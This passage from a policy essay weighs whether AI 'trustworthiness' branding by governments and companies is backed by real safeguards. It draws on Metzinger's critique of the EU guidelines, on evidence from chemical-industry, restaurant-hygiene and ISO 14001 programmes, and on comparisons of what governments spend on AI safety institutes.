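- It can justify its choice of values.
- It doesn't use ethics as a substitute for rights.
- It states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

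None of these conditions requires a company to spend a particular amount, but independent oversight would help outsiders learn whether it had spent anything. Wagner thought the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, came much closer to meeting these conditions than the EU's AI guidelines did.

Metzinger was a member of the expert group that wrote the guidelines he criticized. His slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), list 23 of the 52 experts as from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In a newspaper article, reproduced in part in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also the best in the world. He objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy. In his view, reliable AI would make an untrustworthy government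 better at doing harm. He thought the phrase was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates serving as "elegant public decorations".

Some of his evidence was specific. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the experts removed the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and a section on long-term risks that Metzinger had helped write. Another member, Ursula Pachl, blamed the first change on the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google and Microsoft. The lobbyist declined to comment. Pachl and Metzinger weren't neutral, since both had lost these arguments. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who worked with Metzinger on some of the proposed text, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) that he was also disappointed with the result.

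Metzinger believed that companies wanted to buy time. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he accused them of funding academic research to create the illusion of action. He had also proposed a professorship in the applied ethics of AI at every European university, which would have required actual spending. He told Forschung & Lehre that the EU's draft law completely ignored the proposal.

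In the same interview, Metzinger gave unusually direct support for the claim that Europe sold trust because it was behind. He said nobody wanted to admit that Europe had already lost to China and the United States in some areas of technology. The idea, he said, was that if people couldn't trust American and Chinese technology, ethical technology could become Europe's unique selling point and put it back in front. He spoke two years after the guidelines appeared and couldn't know every official's reasons. But he had taken part in the process and had little reason to invent a motive for an idea he still considered exactly right. He complained that large European companies treated the idea as marketing.

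The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, so the guidelines didn't prevent regulation, though they may have delayed or weakened it. Metzinger could still be right that companies wanted to avoid binding rules.

### Can hollow principles still do some good?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, dismissed AI principles as meaningless, isolated and toothless. Companies can't apply them because people disagree about what they mean, the industry largely ignores ethics, and nothing happens to those who break them.

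But a vague principle can lead to a specific requirement. Experts disagree about how to measure fairness, and some sensible measures conflict. A regulator can still cite the principle as grounds for requiring a developer to choose a measure, publish it and report the results. Others can then check the developer against the measure it chose.

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, defends even promises that a company doesn't yet keep, arguing that a gap between words and actions can stimulate improvement. The same scholars were more cautious in *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), stressing that the effect of a promise depends on how other people respond to it. An ethical principle is therefore more useful in a country with well-funded regulators and journalists than in one without them.

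Mistral's missing safety framework tests this argument. The Future of Life Institute could criticize Mistral for not having a framework because the company had promised to publish one, but the criticism hadn't led Mistral to do so.

Criticism can make companies promise less. If journalists attack a developer that keeps 80 per cent of an ambitious promise and ignore one that promised nothing, other developers may decide to promise nothing. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned about a related mistake called "ethics bashing", in which critics treat all moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour and so lose a method for judging which policies are better.

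A buyer or journalist can avoid both mistakes by checking what the company has set up to support its claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits. A pledge backed by all three could still be empty, but the company has at least spent money on supporting it.

### When chemical companies promised to be careful

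The chemical industry tried trust branding decades before AI companies did. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's bad public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members had to accept codes of conduct on issues such as pollution and accident prevention. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose such codes in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry's problem was public distrust, not weak technology, so its motive was closer to Canada's reason for promoting trust in AI than to the EU's.

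King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used a sample of 1,500 companies and adjusted for each plant's size and products (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Pollution was falling across the industry, but it fell significantly more slowly at members' plants. A member could therefore truthfully advertise that its plants were getting cleaner even as it fell behind nonmembers.

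Later data also looked bad for the programme. In several comparisons, the toxicity-weighted intensity of air pollution from members' plants rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants, while the average plant was cutting its intensity by about 6 per cent a year.

The programme cost members little and had no way to enforce its codes. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Lenox's later paper describes three problems with such programmes: companies with poor records may be the most eager to join, members may make less effort once they have joined, and every company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it contributes.

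The programme seems to have worked much better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from ordinary pollution. Companies may therefore have used the programme to share advice they already had reason to follow. If AI is similar, voluntary promises will improve reliability more than they prevent misuse.

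### What restaurant grades improved

Los Angeles County took a stricter approach to restaurants. Inspectors had long scored their hygiene, but customers didn't see the results until 1998, when the county introduced cards with a grade of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows.

Hygiene scores rose quickly. About a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A before the change. The Transparency Policy Project reports that 58 per cent received an A when the programme began and 83 per cent by 2003. Restaurants also had a financial reason to improve, because revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at those with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

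In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that customers had begun to respond to differences in restaurant hygiene. They estimated that hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent, a result that became a famous example of how information can protect the public.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They used better methods and more and better data on hospital admissions and on illnesses that doctors must report, and the 20 per cent reduction disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Illness there was likely to fall afterwards even without the grades, but in the original comparison the grades appeared to have caused the fall.

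Even under a well-run scheme, buyers' beliefs, sellers' effort and actual safety can change independently. Customers noticed restaurant hygiene grades and restaurants worked to improve them, but there is no reliable evidence that fewer people went to hospital. Some scores may also have risen because inspectors didn't want to deny a restaurant an A by a point or two. An AI certificate could similarly change what companies do and what customers buy without preventing much harm.

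Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised restaurants tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. Restaurants with more repeat customers had stronger incentives to stay clean. Posted grades still improved hygiene significantly, so reputation alone hadn't been enough. AI developers that share a national brand are similarly tempted to rely on its reputation, and grading each company separately would reduce that temptation.

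### What an environmental certificate achieved

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, falls between the chemical industry's programme and the restaurant grades. A certified factory must have an environmental policy, set its own targets, keep records and correct its mistakes, but the standard doesn't set a maximum level of pollution. Outside auditors check the management system, but the factory pays them and doesn't have to publish what they find.

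*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities classed as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after accounting for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. Such adjustments can't rule out every hidden difference. For example, a manager's determination to cut pollution may lead to both certification and lower emissions.

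Smaller studies have found weaker effects. Philippe Barla (2007) examined 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found that certification reduced one kind of water pollution but not two other measures.

| Programme | Who checks | Who sees the results | Penalty for failure | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its first decade | Mostly the company itself | Mostly the company itself | None in practice | Slower cuts in pollution than at non-members, but fewer accidents |
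| Los Angeles hygiene grades | County inspectors | Every customer | A visible low grade, and closure in the worst cases | Higher scores, but no reliable fall in illness |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors whom the factory pays | The factory and its auditors | Loss of the certificate | Larger cuts in emissions in the American study, mixed results in Quebec |

Outside inspection is the clearest difference between Responsible Care's failure on pollution and the partial successes. The chemical association eventually reached a similar conclusion and required its members to get outside certification. Publication and penalties probably help too, but ISO 14001 had some effect even though both were weak. The restaurants show that inspection mainly improves what inspectors measure. Three programmes are too few to settle whether inspection made the difference, because factories and restaurants differ in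 many other ways.

These programmes at least had visible failures to learn from, because factories report their emissions every year and hospitals count salmonella patients. If an AI certificate does nothing to prevent a rare disaster, it could take decades to find out.

### What governments spend on safety

Governments publish more of their budgets than companies do, so researchers can check whether states that promote trust also pay for safety. The easiest figure to find is the budget of a national AI safety institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI and often tests models.

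Canada announced its AI safety institute in 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That year's federal budget included C$2 billion for computing power, also over five years, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*. The government added C$300 million for AI start-ups and adoption. The institute's budget was about 2.2 per cent of the combined C$2.3 billion.

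The 2026 strategy, with trust as its "north star", gave the institute another C$50 million of its C$2.3 billion total, according to *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026). If both sums cover the strategy's five years, the institute's share was about 2.2 per cent, the same as two years earlier, even though trust had become much more prominent.

The C$50 million may not all be new, because the strategy mixes new measures with ones the government had already announced (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). If the C$50 million adds to the money from 2024, the institute has C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap. If it is the same money, the institute still has C$10 million a year, and its share of the combined spending falls to about 1.1 per cent.

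The other figures in the table are rougher. The EU initially set aside €46.5 million for its AI Office, and the table's figure is based on the assumption that this covers the four years from 2024 to 2027. Singapore invested S$50 million in the research centre that became its safety institute, which the table spreads over five years. The British comparison uses the £2 billion over four years that the 2025 spending review gave the government's AI plan.

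| Government | Safety institute or AI Office, per year | Other AI spending, per year | First sum as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$10 million | C$460 million for computing and adoption | 2.2% |
| Canada, 2026 strategy | C$10 million | C$450 million for the rest of the strategy | 2.2% |
| European Union | About €12 million | About €1 billion from research and digital programmes | 1.2% |
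| United Kingdom | About £66 million | About £500 million for the AI plan | 13% |
| Singapore | About S$10 million | At least S$200 million for computing, talent and industry | 5% |
| United States, 2024 | About $10 million | About $3 billion for civilian AI research | 0.3% |

Canada and the EU talk most about trustworthy AI but don't stand out for what they spend on it. The United Kingdom spends the highest share by far, although it promotes itself at least as much as a good place to build AI, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. All four trailing governments do, however, have a higher share than the United States, which gives some support to the idea that trailing states put relatively more into safety. But the American comparison covers research instead of computing and adoption, and federal priorities have changed since 2024.

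The shares are a particularly poor measure of the EU's effort, because the EU makes companies pay for safety work themselves. If an office with €12 million a year led 20 developers to spend an extra €5 million each on testing, it would raise safety investment by €100 million, none of which would appear in its budget. The AI Office also promotes AI, so part of its budget isn't for safety.

The Canadian share also leaves out other safety work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises support for research on models built with safety "at their core" but gives no amount. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) describes the C$2 billion as meeting the needs of researchers as well as companies, so safety researchers can use the public computers too. Because hardware is expensive, a government that buys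 a supercomputer will have a lower safety share than one that doesn't, even if their safety institutes are identical.

The shares also don't show how much money each institute has. Singapore's share is more than twice Canada's, but both countries' institutes have far less than the British one's £66 million. At C$200,000 a person, C$10 million a year would pay for about 50 specialists, with nothing left for computing power. Whether 50 people are enough depends on what developers let them see and whether anyone has to act on what they find. Better evidence of safety than an institute's budget would be the number of models it tested before release and the number that developers then fixed or held back.
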